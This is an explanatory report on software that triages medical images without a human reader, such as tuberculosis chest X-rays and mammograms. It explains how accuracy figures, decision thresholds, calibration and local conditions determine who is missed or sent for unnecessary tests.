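# Automated Triage of Medical Images Without a Human Reader: Automation Bias and Decision Thresholds

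## What it means for software alone to decide who gets the next test

In automated triage of medical images, software sorts patients by analysing pictures of the body, such as chest X-rays, mammograms or close-up photographs of moles. With most such software, a reader (a person trained to interpret the image, such as a radiologist, dermatologist or retinal grader) still looks at every picture. In some programmes no reader does, and the software's result alone determines whether a patient gets the next test.

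Suppose a woman who feels well has a chest X-ray at a mobile tuberculosis screening unit. Software scores the digital image from 0 to 100, with higher scores indicating greater suspicion of disease, and gives her 41. (That need not mean a 41% chance of tuberculosis.) The programme has set its threshold, the score at or above which a person goes on to the next step, at 50, so she goes home. If she had scored 50, staff would have asked her for sputum and a laboratory would have looked for the bacteria in it. This confirmatory test is slower and more expensive than software on an X-ray, but more accurate. Because her score is below the threshold, she is AI-negative, and if she does have tuberculosis, she is a missed case. The numbers are fictitious, but the procedure follows the World Health Organization (WHO) tuberculosis guidance, in which the user picks the threshold and people who score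 at or above it get further tests.

### Four uses of imaging software

The word "triage" does not reliably indicate who looks at the image. In US device regulation, it refers to software that brings urgent images to a doctor's attention sooner. WHO uses it for sorting people who come to a clinic, and uses "screening" when people have not sought care. The Berlin company Vara calls a product "autonomous triage" when it reports mammograms no radiologist has read. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, argue that the place of AI in the clinical workflow gets too little attention. AI may put cases in order before a clinician reviews them, or interpret them without any review. The important question for the patient is who sees an image that the software labels negative.

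If the software only reorders a worklist, a radiologist still reads every scan. The program checks scans as they arrive and gives the suspicious ones priority, which helps in emergencies such as bleeding inside the skull. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first product of this kind in 2018, for strokes in which a large artery is blocked, according to *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*. The US regulation, in the text that FindLaw reproduces, specifies that such a device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and standard care remains the default for everyone. A patient with a bleed and a low score may still wait longer because others move ahead of her.

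Other software advises the reader on the image itself. Vara's post on its own certification distinguishes older detection aids, which mark a region and leave the reader to judge it, from newer diagnosis aids, which also grade how suspicious the region is. Moleanalyzer pro, a program for pigmented skin lesions, is also advisory. NICE, the institute that assesses health technologies for England, describes it as extra information for deciding on a biopsy. Most of the computer-aided detection devices that the FDA has authorised are advisory too, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The reader sees every image and makes the decision, but may look less carefully once a result is on the screen. This concern is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated result instead of checking for oneself, even when the result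 is wrong.

Rule-out is the use of software to declare some images normal so that no one reads them, while human readers get the rest. In 2022, the company Oxipit obtained European clearance for ChestLink, which sends out reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities and passes all others to a radiologist (The Verge, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). In September 2026, Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal mammograms and leaves each of the others to at least one radiologist. The certificate covers only organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*).

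Even with certification, routine use is some way off, and Vara itself expects no screening programme to switch overnight. Constantin also points out that the company's best-known study tested a different mode from the one certified. According to MedTech Dive, the study included more than 460,000 women, whose mammograms were all read twice, with AI support for a little over half of the women and without it for the rest. The study therefore tested AI as advice to readers, and it is only indirect evidence about what happens to images that nobody reads.

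Radiologists have resisted letting software go from advising them to ruling out disease on its own. In a 2020 joint letter cited by The Verge, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America argued that autonomous AI was not ready for the clinic because programs were inconsistent and often did worse on patients outside the settings where they were developed. Regulators can also return autonomous software to an advisory role. The company behold.ai said it had clearance in 2020 for its software to diagnose normal chest X-rays, yet in 2022 UK regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision.

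With an automated gate, the fullest form of automation, software alone decides for every image whether the person goes on to the next test or specialist. In tuberculosis, WHO accepts software in place of a reader for people aged 15 and over. In skin cancer, the program DERM analyses magnified smartphone photographs of a lesion after a family doctor's urgent referral. NICE explains that people whose lesions are labelled "benign" are discharged from the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for, while a dermatologist remotely reviews cases labelled as cancer or pre-cancer. In diabetic eye disease, the FDA cleared software called IDx-DR in 2018. Vara's post describes it as the first autonomous AI in diagnostic imaging.

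A clinic can use the same program with or without a human reader. NICE notes that DERM can also run with a second read, in which a health professional reviews the case after the software has given its result. Another company, Lunit, makes chest X-ray products that use similar technology for very different purposes. One flags two urgent findings, fluid around the lung and air in the chest cavity, and the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces rules out basing clinical decisions on its results alone. Another was among the three packages whose accuracy WHO reviewed for tuberculosis, where a low score can end the investigation.

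For a person with a low score, rule-out and the automated gate have the same result, because no person reads the image in either case. They differ in what happens to everyone else, and a gate is usually more ambitious. Rule-out removes the images that look most clearly normal, whereas a gate has to sort the doubtful ones too. Some hospital managers would like to go further than current rules allow. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), the head of New York's public hospital system told a conference that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation permitted it. That is a proposal from an employer with costs to cut, and the article cites no trial to support it.

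### What the accuracy figures mean

An invented example illustrates how the software's decisions affect the people it screens. Of 10,000 people who have an image taken, 100 have the disease, so the prevalence (the share of the group with the disease) is 1%. At the chosen threshold, the software flags 85% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of people who don't have it unflagged (its specificity).

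| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| At or above the threshold: confirmatory test | 85 | 1,485 | 1,570 |
| Below the threshold: no further test | 15 | 8,415 | 8,430 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The software finds 85 of the 100 cases and misses 15. It also sends 1,485 healthy people for a test they do not need and correctly clears the other 8,415.

Sensitivity and specificity start from what is true of the patient and give the chance of a result. A patient or a clinic has the result and wants to know what is true, which is what the predictive values give. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 85 of 1,570, or 5.4%, so the clinic carries out about 18 confirmatory tests for each case it finds (assuming that the confirmatory test makes no errors of its own). The negative predictive value is the share of AI-negative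 people who do not have the disease: 8,415 of 8,430, or 99.8%. With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence, the general formulas are:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

NPV = (Sp × (1 − p)) / (Sp × (1 − p) + (1 − Se) × p)

A vendor could truthfully quote a negative predictive value of 99.8%, but the figure is high mostly because the disease is rare. Since 99% of the 10,000 people are healthy, a rule that sent everyone home without looking at any image would have a negative predictive value of 99%. The software still misses 15 of every 100 people who are ill, and sensitivity is the more informative number for judging missed cases.

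Predictive values also change with disease prevalence, even when the software stays the same. WHO puts tuberculosis prevalence below 5% in typical screening populations and at 10–20% among people who come to a clinic and are triaged there. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity both stayed at 85% (in practice they may not), the software would find 850 cases and miss 150. The positive predictive value would rise to 38.6% and the negative predictive value would fall to 98.1%.

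The gate misses 15 cases, but it reduces the number of confirmatory tests from the 10,000 needed to find every case to 1,570. Human readers miss cases too. WHO's guideline group compared software with people reading the same kind of X-rays and saw little difference, because the two ranges of accuracy overlapped so much. The group also noted that in many places the person reading the film has no training in radiology. A fair comparison is therefore between the gate and the reader the clinic could actually have employed, if it could have employed one at all.

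A human reader can detect other lung disease, which the tuberculosis packages that WHO reviewed could not. None of these figures measures that advantage, so a patient with a tumour and no tuberculosis could count among the 8,415 "correctly left alone".

### The cervical-smear precedent

Machines were clearing slides on their own well before deep learning. For a Pap smear, a test for early signs of cervical cancer, a technologist must search a few hundred thousand cells on a glass slide for what may be a few abnormal ones. Bengtsson and Malm (2014), in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*, calculate that a technologist who keeps to the recommended limit of 70 samples in a seven-hour day must still inspect about three microscope fields a second. The first attempt at automation, the American Cytoanalyzer, failed in the early 1960s because its circuits could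 not distinguish clumps of blood and overlapping cells from cancer cells. It classified every slide as suspicious, so its specificity was zero.

Later designers aimed at what Bengtsson and Malm call "prescreening", an older name for rule-out, in which a machine would pass a reasonably large share of slides as normal with no human inspection and technologists would screen the rest. NeoPath's AutoPap brought this approach to market in stages. The FDA first approved AutoPap in 1995 for quality control. At the end of 1997, according to CDC's *Automated Rescreening of Pap Smear Slides*, the FDA still limited it to rechecking smears that had already been read as negative. In January 1998 an FDA advisory committee met to discuss using it as a primary screener that would pick out smears for "no further review".

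The FDA granted approval on 5 May 1998, with limits listed in Beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated*, a copy of the FDA record. AutoPap could mark up to 25% of successfully processed slides as needing no further review, and it had to select at least 15% for a second manual review. Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high-risk, which included those from women with an earlier abnormal result, an HIV infection or vaginal bleeding, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Automated Screening of Pap Smears Improves Accuracy*. On 10,000 slides, AutoPap could therefore leave at most 2,500 unread, whereas the gate in the invented cohort sends home 8,430 people.

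Oncology NEWS International also reported a pre-approval study of 25,000 smears in which AutoPap helped to catch 33% more abnormal cells than standard laboratory practice. That figure reflects the combined performance of the software and technologists who knew which slides ranked as most suspicious. It does not measure how many abnormal slides were among those sent straight to the archive. Bengtsson and Malm judged in 2014 that the commercial systems had made little difference to the cost of screening.

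The AutoPap limits were one answer to two questions that everyone who deploys triage software without a human reader now faces: where to set the threshold, and who will notice if it is wrong. Raising the threshold spares healthy people a test but misses some who are ill. The 15 ill people missed in the cohort have gone home without anyone looking at their images, and that day nothing in the clinic's records distinguishes them from the 8,415 who are well.

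## How a decision threshold is chosen

Whoever sets a threshold also decides how many unnecessary tests to accept for each case found. Suppose the software's results in the hypothetical cohort of 10,000 people came from a threshold of 50, the same as at the mobile tuberculosis unit. The programme then lowers the threshold to 30, which raises sensitivity to 95% and reduces specificity to 60%.

| | Threshold 50 | Threshold 30 | Difference |
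|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cases found | 85 | 95 | +10 |
| Missed cases | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Unnecessary confirmatory tests | 1,485 | 3,960 | +2,475 |
| All confirmatory tests | 1,570 | 4,055 | +2,485 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 finds ten more cases but adds 2,475 unnecessary tests, or about 248 per extra case. Choosing 30 over 50 implies that finding one more case is worth at least that many unnecessary tests, and staying at 50 implies that it is worth fewer, even if nobody in the programme has made that judgement explicitly. The average at 30, about 42 unnecessary tests per case found, can mislead because it includes 85 cases, out of 95, that would have been found at 50 anyway.

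### When a test is worth doing

Take one person and let r be her probability of having the disease. B is the benefit of testing her if she has it, meaning how much better off she is when the test finds the disease than when she goes home with it. C is the harm of testing her if she does not have it, which includes the worry and discomfort as well as the laboratory's time and money. Testing her brings an expected benefit of r × B and an expected harm of (1 − r) × C, so it is worth doing when

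r × B ≥ (1 − r) × C, or equivalently r ≥ C / (C + B).

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the same derivation in terms of profit and loss. Only the ratio of B to C matters, which helps because few people could put an absolute number on either. If finding a case is worth 99 unnecessary tests, the programme should test anyone whose risk is at least 1 in 100. If it is worth 500, the cut-off falls to 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer a doctor's values from her habits. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Her cut-off is a 10% risk. Since nine of the ten biopsies are unnecessary, she regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary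 biopsy.

Medicine got this approach largely from Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease when a doctor can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test first. The doctor should do nothing below the lower cut-off, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. An automated gate needs the lower cut-off. The formula above simplifies it by assuming that the confirmatory test is never wrong. B also depends on what happens after the test. If the clinic has no drugs to give, finding the disease does the patient little good, so the cut-off should be higher.

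The woman who scored 41 at the mobile unit is one of 2,485 people who scored between the two thresholds. Ten of them have tuberculosis, a risk of 0.4%. A programme that would accept 99 unnecessary tests to find one case has a cut-off of 1% and should send her home, while one that would accept 500 should test her. The positive predictive value among everyone scoring 30 or more is 2.3%, which would wrongly lead the first programme to test her. It is above 1% only because the high scorers raise it. The programme should instead use the risk among the people whom lowering the threshold would add.

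### The same rule on a curve

Researchers usually show the available thresholds on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each threshold, the curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy people the software flags, which is 1 minus specificity. Lowering the threshold moves the programme up and to the right along the curve, which is steep at first and flattens as the easy cases run out.

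A small step along the curve adds some sensitivity, which is worth that gain × p × B, with p again standing for prevalence. It also adds false alarms, which cost that increase × (1 − p) × C. The programme should keep lowering the threshold until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

slope = ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B).

At a prevalence of 1%, a programme that counts finding a case as worth 99 tests needs a slope of at least 99 × 1/99 = 1 to justify lowering its threshold. A programme that counts a case as worth 500 tests needs a slope of about 0.2. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 raises sensitivity by 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 25, a slope of 0.4. That is steep enough for the second programme but not the first, so the curve leads to the same choices as the probability rule.

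Many studies choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, without weighing a detected case against an unnecessary test. Because the index treats sensitivity and specificity alike, it selects the point on a smooth ROC curve where the slope is 1, which is best only if B/C equals (1 − p)/p. Using the index therefore values a case at 99 unnecessary tests when prevalence is 1%, but at nine when prevalence is 10%. It is hard to see why a patient's tuberculosis should matter about a tenth as much where the disease is more common. Rousson and Zumbrunn tried the index on a model of death from coronary heart disease. They found that as the real weights moved away from those the index implies, the cut-off it selected soon did worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

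Net benefit puts the whole comparison into one number. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) as a way to judge a prediction model by the consequences of using it. In the notation used here:

net benefit = Se × p − (1 − Sp) × (1 − p) × (C / B).

The first term counts the cases found. The second counts the unnecessary tests, converted into cases at the chosen exchange rate. Multiplied by 10,000, the results for the cohort are:

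| | A case is worth 99 tests | A case is worth 500 tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test no one | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 50 | 70 | 82 |
| Threshold 30 | 55 | 87 |
| Test everyone | 0 | 80 |

If finding a case is worth 99 unnecessary tests, the 1,485 unnecessary tests at threshold 50 cancel out 15 of the 85 cases found, leaving a net benefit of 70. The higher threshold has the greater net benefit in the first column and the lower threshold in the second, and the two are equal at 248 tests per case. The first and last rows are also real options. If a case were worth more than 1,188 unnecessary tests, the programme should switch the software off and test everybody. If it were worth fewer than about 17, the programme should not screen at all. Decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs, so people with different values can find the best option for them.

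### Why a score of 0.5 is not a 50% risk

A programme that wants to test everyone with at least a 1% risk can set the threshold at 1 on a scale of 0 to 100 only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people who score 20 have the disease, about 40% of those who score 40, and so on. Software can rank people by risk very well and still be badly calibrated. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing a model's predicted risks by ten. Every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, so the area under the ROC curve, the usual summary of how well a model separates ill from healthy people, does not change. But a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer would be told that his risk was 4%, and he might well refuse a biopsy he needed.

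Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, scored 114,229 mammograms from one US centre with Mirai, an open-source model that gives a one-year risk score for breast cancer. Of the mammograms that scored above 0.50, 94% came from women with no cancer diagnosis within the year. Their published counts show that about 0.85% of mammograms scoring between 0.20 and 0.30 were from women with cancer, compared with about 1.2% of those scoring between 0.30 and 0.40. A 1% risk in that population therefore corresponded to a score of roughly 0.3. Someone who read the scores as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.01 would have ruled out no images.

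The remedy is to collect scores and confirmed diagnoses for people like those the programme will serve, and to measure how common the disease is at each score level. Analysts can then convert the scores into probabilities. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* makes this conversion a first step whenever a test produces a measurement rather than a risk. Alternatively, analysts can apply the slope rule to the original scores, using only the sensitivity and specificity at each threshold and the local prevalence. Both methods require confirmatory tests in people with low scores, because otherwise nobody knows how many of them are ill.

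In tuberculosis work, "calibration" can also mean choosing a threshold that suits local conditions. WHO's 2021 toolkit, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, uses the word this way. A programme can choose a suitable threshold even when the software's scores are far from true probabilities.

### Four ways to set a threshold

Under **fixed sensitivity**, the programme decides what share of cases it must find and uses the highest threshold that achieves it. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a review by Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), reports that WHO guidance recommends this for tuberculosis, with each programme defining a target that fits its setting and then using local data to find the matching threshold. A target of finding nine cases in ten is easy to explain and to audit, at least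 in principle, but it doesn't account for how many unnecessary tests are needed to meet it. In the cohort, moving from 85% to 95% sensitivity requires 248 unnecessary tests for each additional case found, and finding the last five cases by testing everyone would require 1,188 for each.

Checking a sensitivity target also takes a large study. WHO calculates that a programme expecting a sensitivity of about 90% needs 138 confirmed cases to measure it to within five percentage points. If 2% of the population has tuberculosis, staff must screen 6,900 people to find that many cases, and give every one of them a confirmatory test regardless of score. At a prevalence of 0.5%, they must screen 27,600. Using existing patient records can reduce this number, but the known cases may be sicker than those a screening van would find, which would make the sensitivity estimate too high.

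**Weighed harms.** The formulas above use this method. In theory it is the right one, since the other three all imply a value of B/C without stating it, but in practice somebody must supply the number. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (Fan, Thompson and colleagues, 2023, most of them at the FDA) takes the value for US mammography from earlier research on how radiologists behave. The earlier researchers assumed that experienced radiologists already work at the best point on their ROC curve, measured the slope there and solved for the ratio. They got 162, give or take 14%, which means that correctly identifying a woman with cancer counts 162 times as much as correctly identifying a woman without it.

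This is ingenious, but it assumes that American radiologists recall the right number of women. If fear of lawsuits makes them recall too many, the figure of 162 includes the effect of that fear as though it were a benefit to patients. Fan and colleagues decline to use the figure for Europe, where radiologists recall fewer women and two of them usually read each mammogram. Bernstein and colleagues object more broadly that such values are hard to define and hard to justify on economic or ethical grounds. That is true, but a programme that chooses a threshold without stating a value still makes the judgement implicitly. It can at least calculate which values would change its decision. In the cohort, people who disagree about whether a case is worth 300 tests or 900 can still agree on threshold 30.

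The supply of tests often limits the choice of threshold, and WHO's toolkit accepts that budgets and stocks may influence it. If a programme can carry out 2,000 confirmatory tests, it can use a threshold of 50, which requires 1,570 tests, but not a threshold of 30, which requires 4,055. The programme that values a case at 500 tests then has to use the same threshold as the one that values it at 99. It could use its 430 spare tests on people who score just below 50. This would find about two more cases if the disease were equally common across scores from 30 to 50, and perhaps slightly more if, as expected, risk rises with the score.

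The programme should not set a threshold of 30 and test people in order of arrival until the supplies run out, because patients are worse off when a threshold flags more people than the laboratory can test. It would use 2,000 tests on a random half or so of the 4,055 people flagged and find about 47 cases, compared with 85 at the stricter threshold.

The argument against letting capacity set the threshold is that the number of test kits is unrelated to how ill people are. If tuberculosis became more common, more people would score highly, and a programme with a fixed number of tests would have to raise its threshold just when it should be testing more people. The cap is also a budget decision, which may be wrong. If finding a case is worth 500 unnecessary tests, the cohort data support buying another 2,055 kits.

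A programme can choose the threshold at which the new system does no worse than current practice. For mammography, Bernstein and colleagues include a threshold at which the total number of missed cancers is no higher than when radiologists read every mammogram. This approach avoids an argument about values, and it may be a sensible starting point where readers are good. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, a Dutch study, offers some support. During routine work, 21 radiologists rated their suspicion on a continuous scale, across 40,829 screening records with 315 cancers. They recalled 2.33% of the women. A stricter cut-off would have found substantially fewer cancers, and a looser one would have found relatively few more.

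Elsewhere the existing practice may not be worth copying, and many tuberculosis programmes have no trained reader to match. "No worse" is also ambiguous. Suppose a reader finds 90 of the cohort's 100 cases and sends 1,900 healthy people for tests. Threshold 50 would send fewer healthy people for tests than she does but miss more cases, and threshold 30 would do the reverse. Even if the totals match exactly, different people may be missed. The software may find ten people she would have missed and miss ten she would have found, who could fairly object even though the total is unchanged.

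### What changes when the reader leaves

A threshold that worked for software used with a human reader may be too high or too low without one, depending on which images the reader used to see.

Suppose first that a radiologist reads all 10,000 images and catches 60% of the cases that score below the threshold. Everyone flagged gets a confirmatory test, and for simplicity, assume the radiologist flags no additional healthy people. She catches nine of the 15 cases the software misses at threshold 50, and three of the five it misses at threshold 30. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 therefore raises the total found from 94 to 98, with 2,475 more unnecessary tests, or about 619 per extra case. A programme willing to accept up to 500 unnecessary tests per extra case should stay at 50. If it then removes the radiologist, lowering the threshold would find ten more cases, at about 248 unnecessary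 tests each, so by its own standard it should move to 30.

Suppose a human reader checks only the flagged images and decides who needs the test. She recognises everyone who is ill and dismisses 80% of the false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 then finds ten more cases but leads to 495 more unnecessary tests, about 50 per extra case, and she has 2,485 more images to read. Even a programme that would accept no more than 99 unnecessary tests per extra case should probably choose 30. Without her, all the false alarms go straight to the laboratory, which raises the number of unnecessary tests per extra case to about 248, so the programme should return to 50.

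The share of missed cases that a reader would catch is a guess here and is hard to measure in a real clinic, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. WHO's toolkit similarly advises that programmes may put more emphasis on sensitivity if a trained reader or another screening step follows the software, while efficiency may matter more if people have already passed an earlier screen and go directly from the software to the diagnostic test. It also describes a compromise in which the software decides alone but a reader reviews a sample of the images it called normal, such as 10%. This would help few patients directly, but it would give the programme some idea of what it was missing.

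Deployers should therefore ask whether a recommended threshold was meant for software working alone or with a reader. As with the AutoPap study, a result for software and reader together can overstate how well the software performs alone. In the first example, the two together find 94% of cases at threshold 50, while the software alone finds 85%.

### Who should choose

Developers know their software better than anyone else does, but they know the least about the clinics that will use it. According to WHO's toolkit, many tuberculosis products come without a preset threshold. Some manufacturers do recommend one, but in the evaluations that WHO's guideline group reviewed, the accuracy of the same program at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. A developer could reasonably publish sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, but it is much less clear why the developer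 should decide how many unnecessary sputum tests are acceptable for each case found in another country.

The deployer, meaning the hospital or health programme that runs the software, could choose the threshold instead. Nguyen and colleagues call this a programmatic decision and not merely a technical one, because it depends on local priorities, prevalence and laboratory capacity. But the deployer pays for every test, and a missed case does not affect its budget in the same way. WHO's fictional example of a prison system shows how this can distort the choice. At a threshold of 10, the programme misses 14 of about 3,000 cases and spends $1.83 million on confirmatory tests, or $614 per case found. At a threshold of 99, it misses 93% of the cases but spends only $62,585, or $327 per case found. The higher threshold looks better on cost per case, a common measure of value for money, even though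 it makes the programme useless. The toolkit warns that the costs of missed diagnoses are "less concrete" than those of unnecessary tests, which gives a manager defending a budget a strong reason to focus on the cost of tests.

As early as 1975, McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein noted in *Primer on Certain Elements of Medical Decision Making* that the best cut-off depends on whether a physician is concerned with health costs, financial costs or the information a test provides.

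A regulator can restrain a deployer's self-interest, as the FDA did when it allowed AutoPap to leave no more than a quarter of slides unread. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators might require deployers to test on local data and then use the threshold at which total missed cancers do not increase. A regulator's limits are useful as a minimum standard but less suitable as a complete answer, because a single national threshold would fit some clinics badly and a regulator seldom knows how many tests a district laboratory can run.

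The people who have the images taken bear the harm of both missed cases and unnecessary tests, but they weigh those harms differently. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants any dangerous cancer found early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. A doctor can talk with each patient and adjust, but an automated gate normally applies one threshold to everyone, so somebody has to choose a single value of B/C for people who disagree about it.

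The people being screened can be asked a question that requires no mathematics, such as "Of 249 people with scores like yours, about one has tuberculosis. Would you want the sputum test?" Their answers would give an independent check on the number of tests accepted per case found, which the deployer has an interest in keeping low. They would not settle the matter, because the person who says yes usually does not pay for the test, and a programme still has to compare it with other uses of the money. It is probably best for a public body that includes patients to set and publish the exchange rate between cases and tests, and for the deployer to find the score that matches it. Bernstein and colleagues also see the acceptable level of error as a policy decision for several groups, including patients. If the deployer cannot afford the tests that the published rate requires, it should have to say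 so publicly and state how many cases it expects to miss.

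## Why one threshold does not fit every place: tuberculosis screening

Tuberculosis screening is the clearest case in which software output alone determines who gets a confirmatory test. That test is usually a molecular test for the bacterium's genetic material in sputum. Many countries use the same few software products, so researchers can compare how one product performs in very different places.

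WHO's 2021 recommendation accepts software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. It is conditional, so programmes need not adopt it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It covers only frontal digital X-rays, and WHO did not know whether it would hold for film. The evidence came from laboratory-confirmed disease in the lungs, so the recommendation may not apply to tuberculosis elsewhere in the body or to cases that doctors diagnose without a positive laboratory test. Other brands qualify only if outside testing shows that they perform no worse than the three products WHO reviewed.

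By 2024 those three products had new versions and many competitors, and WHO invited manufacturers to submit software for independent evaluation. FIND, a Geneva foundation that assesses diagnostic tests, ran the products on its own validation platform. Six met WHO's standards, according to a June 2025 announcement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15. Its policy statement, *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025), contains FIND's report, which analyses community screening separately from screening in health facilities. A programme that buys an approved product must still find its own threshold. In *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of how this software performs in different groups, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out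 that neither WHO document sets a universal one.

### How WHO compared software with readers

The 2021 guideline group used three independent evaluations of CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR, the only such products with a European CE mark by January 2020. The group did not know which results belonged to which brand.

To compare the products on equal terms, the analysts set each one to find 90% of the laboratory-confirmed cases and recorded its specificity at that threshold. WHO then compared those figures with the accuracy of human readers in the same studies.

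| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| WHO target | above 90% | above 70% |
| Screening: software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening: human readers | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Clinic triage: software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
| Clinic triage: human readers | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The overlap explains why WHO saw little difference between software and readers, but the ranges are too wide for planning a programme. At a specificity of 23%, the software sends 77 of every 100 people without tuberculosis for a sputum test, and at 66% it sends 34. Neither software nor readers reached the 2014 specificity target in screening. WHO (2025) has since replaced that target with separate profiles for three types of screening tool.

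WHO did not pool the results into one estimate, citing only "specific methodological challenges". The evaluations covered different populations and settings, so an average probably would not have matched any real programme anyway.

The method also favoured the software, because the analysts chose each threshold after they knew who had tuberculosis. The comparison therefore shows what a product can do with the right local threshold, which a new programme lacks the data to find. Because accuracy varied so much between settings, the guideline calls local calibration essential.

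### When prevalence changes and when sensitivity changes

If a programme moves its software from a clinic to a village where tuberculosis is less common, the lower prevalence by itself changes the predictive values but not the share of people with tuberculosis that the software detects.

The programme may still want a new threshold, because the slope rule depends on prevalence. In the invented cohort, where prevalence was 1%, the programme that valued finding one case at 99 unnecessary tests kept its threshold at 50. If prevalence were 10%, a slope of only about 0.09 would justify a lower threshold, and the programme should move to 30. It can work this out from the new prevalence without measuring the software's accuracy again.

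That shortcut fails if the case mix also changes, meaning how advanced the disease is and which other lung conditions people have. Patients at a clinic have often been coughing for weeks, while community screening also finds people whose disease is early and barely visible. Suppose the software flags 95% of advanced cases and 45% of early ones. If 80 of the cohort's 100 cases are advanced, it finds 76 advanced cases and nine early ones, which gives the same 85% sensitivity as before. If only 40 are advanced, it finds 38 advanced cases and 27 early ones, and sensitivity falls to 65%. The number of missed cases rises from 15 to 35, although the software, threshold and prevalence are the same. The negative predictive value falls only from 99.8% to 99.6%, so a programme that monitored nothing else could easily miss the change.

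Chen and colleagues report that sensitivity was 12 to 17 percentage points lower for people whose sputum contained too few bacteria to see under a microscope than for people with visible bacteria. They also report that in rural South Africa, almost 80% of confirmed cases had no symptoms, and expert radiologists read 19 of 99 X-rays from people with tuberculosis as normal. A lower threshold can catch some cases with faint signs on the X-ray, but an X-ray that looks normal has few signs for the software to detect.

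*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested version 7 of CAD4TB on 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without, from five community studies in South Africa. Finding 90% of the cases required a threshold of 5 out of 100, compared with the developer's threshold of 50. Specificity at 5 was 44.9%. Raising the threshold to 10 reduced sensitivity to 85%.

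Two of the five studies collected sputum only from people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray, so they could not find cases among people with neither, and the true sensitivity may be lower than reported. They also left out many healthy people with clear X-rays, which probably makes the specificity look worse than it would be across everyone screened. Even so, Scott and colleagues estimated that using the software to choose who got a molecular test would cost 20–53% less per case found and treated than testing everyone, although it would find fewer cases.

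Clinic patients are a different group. *Head-to-head comparison of diagnostic accuracy of TB screening tests* enrolled adults in five countries who had been coughing for at least two weeks, and 22% of them had confirmed tuberculosis. Chen and colleagues report that CAD4TB achieved 90% sensitivity and 70.3% specificity in a five-country cohort of people with symptoms, at a threshold chosen to suit that cohort. The task is not always easier with sicker patients. Among hospital patients in Lima, qXR found about 91% of cases, but its specificity was only 32–44%, probably because so many of the patients had other lung disease.

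Community screening does not always give poor results. *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* used X-rays from Kenya's 2016 national survey and estimated a specificity of 83.3% for CAD4TB version 6 at 95% sensitivity. Only 14.5% of the people with usable X-rays had a sputum test, so the estimate relies on a statistical model for the rest. The contrast with South Africa is still a reason to test the software locally before assuming that either country's results apply.

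### HIV, earlier tuberculosis and age

Tuberculosis can look less typical on an X-ray in people with advanced HIV. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues recruited 1,978 adults at three sites in Zambia and fixed the AI's thresholds beforehand (*Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, 2024). Chen and colleagues report that the AI's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 72% in people without HIV, compared with 82% and 65% in people with HIV.

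A different threshold cannot fully correct this. In Zambia, both sensitivity and specificity were lower for people with HIV, which means that the software was worse at telling ill people from healthy ones. If HIV had only lowered scores, specificity would have risen as sensitivity fell, and a lower threshold would have returned both to their previous levels. Restoring 90% sensitivity for people with HIV would push specificity below 65%. Scott and colleagues found the same pattern, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 for people with HIV and 0.85 for people without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance).

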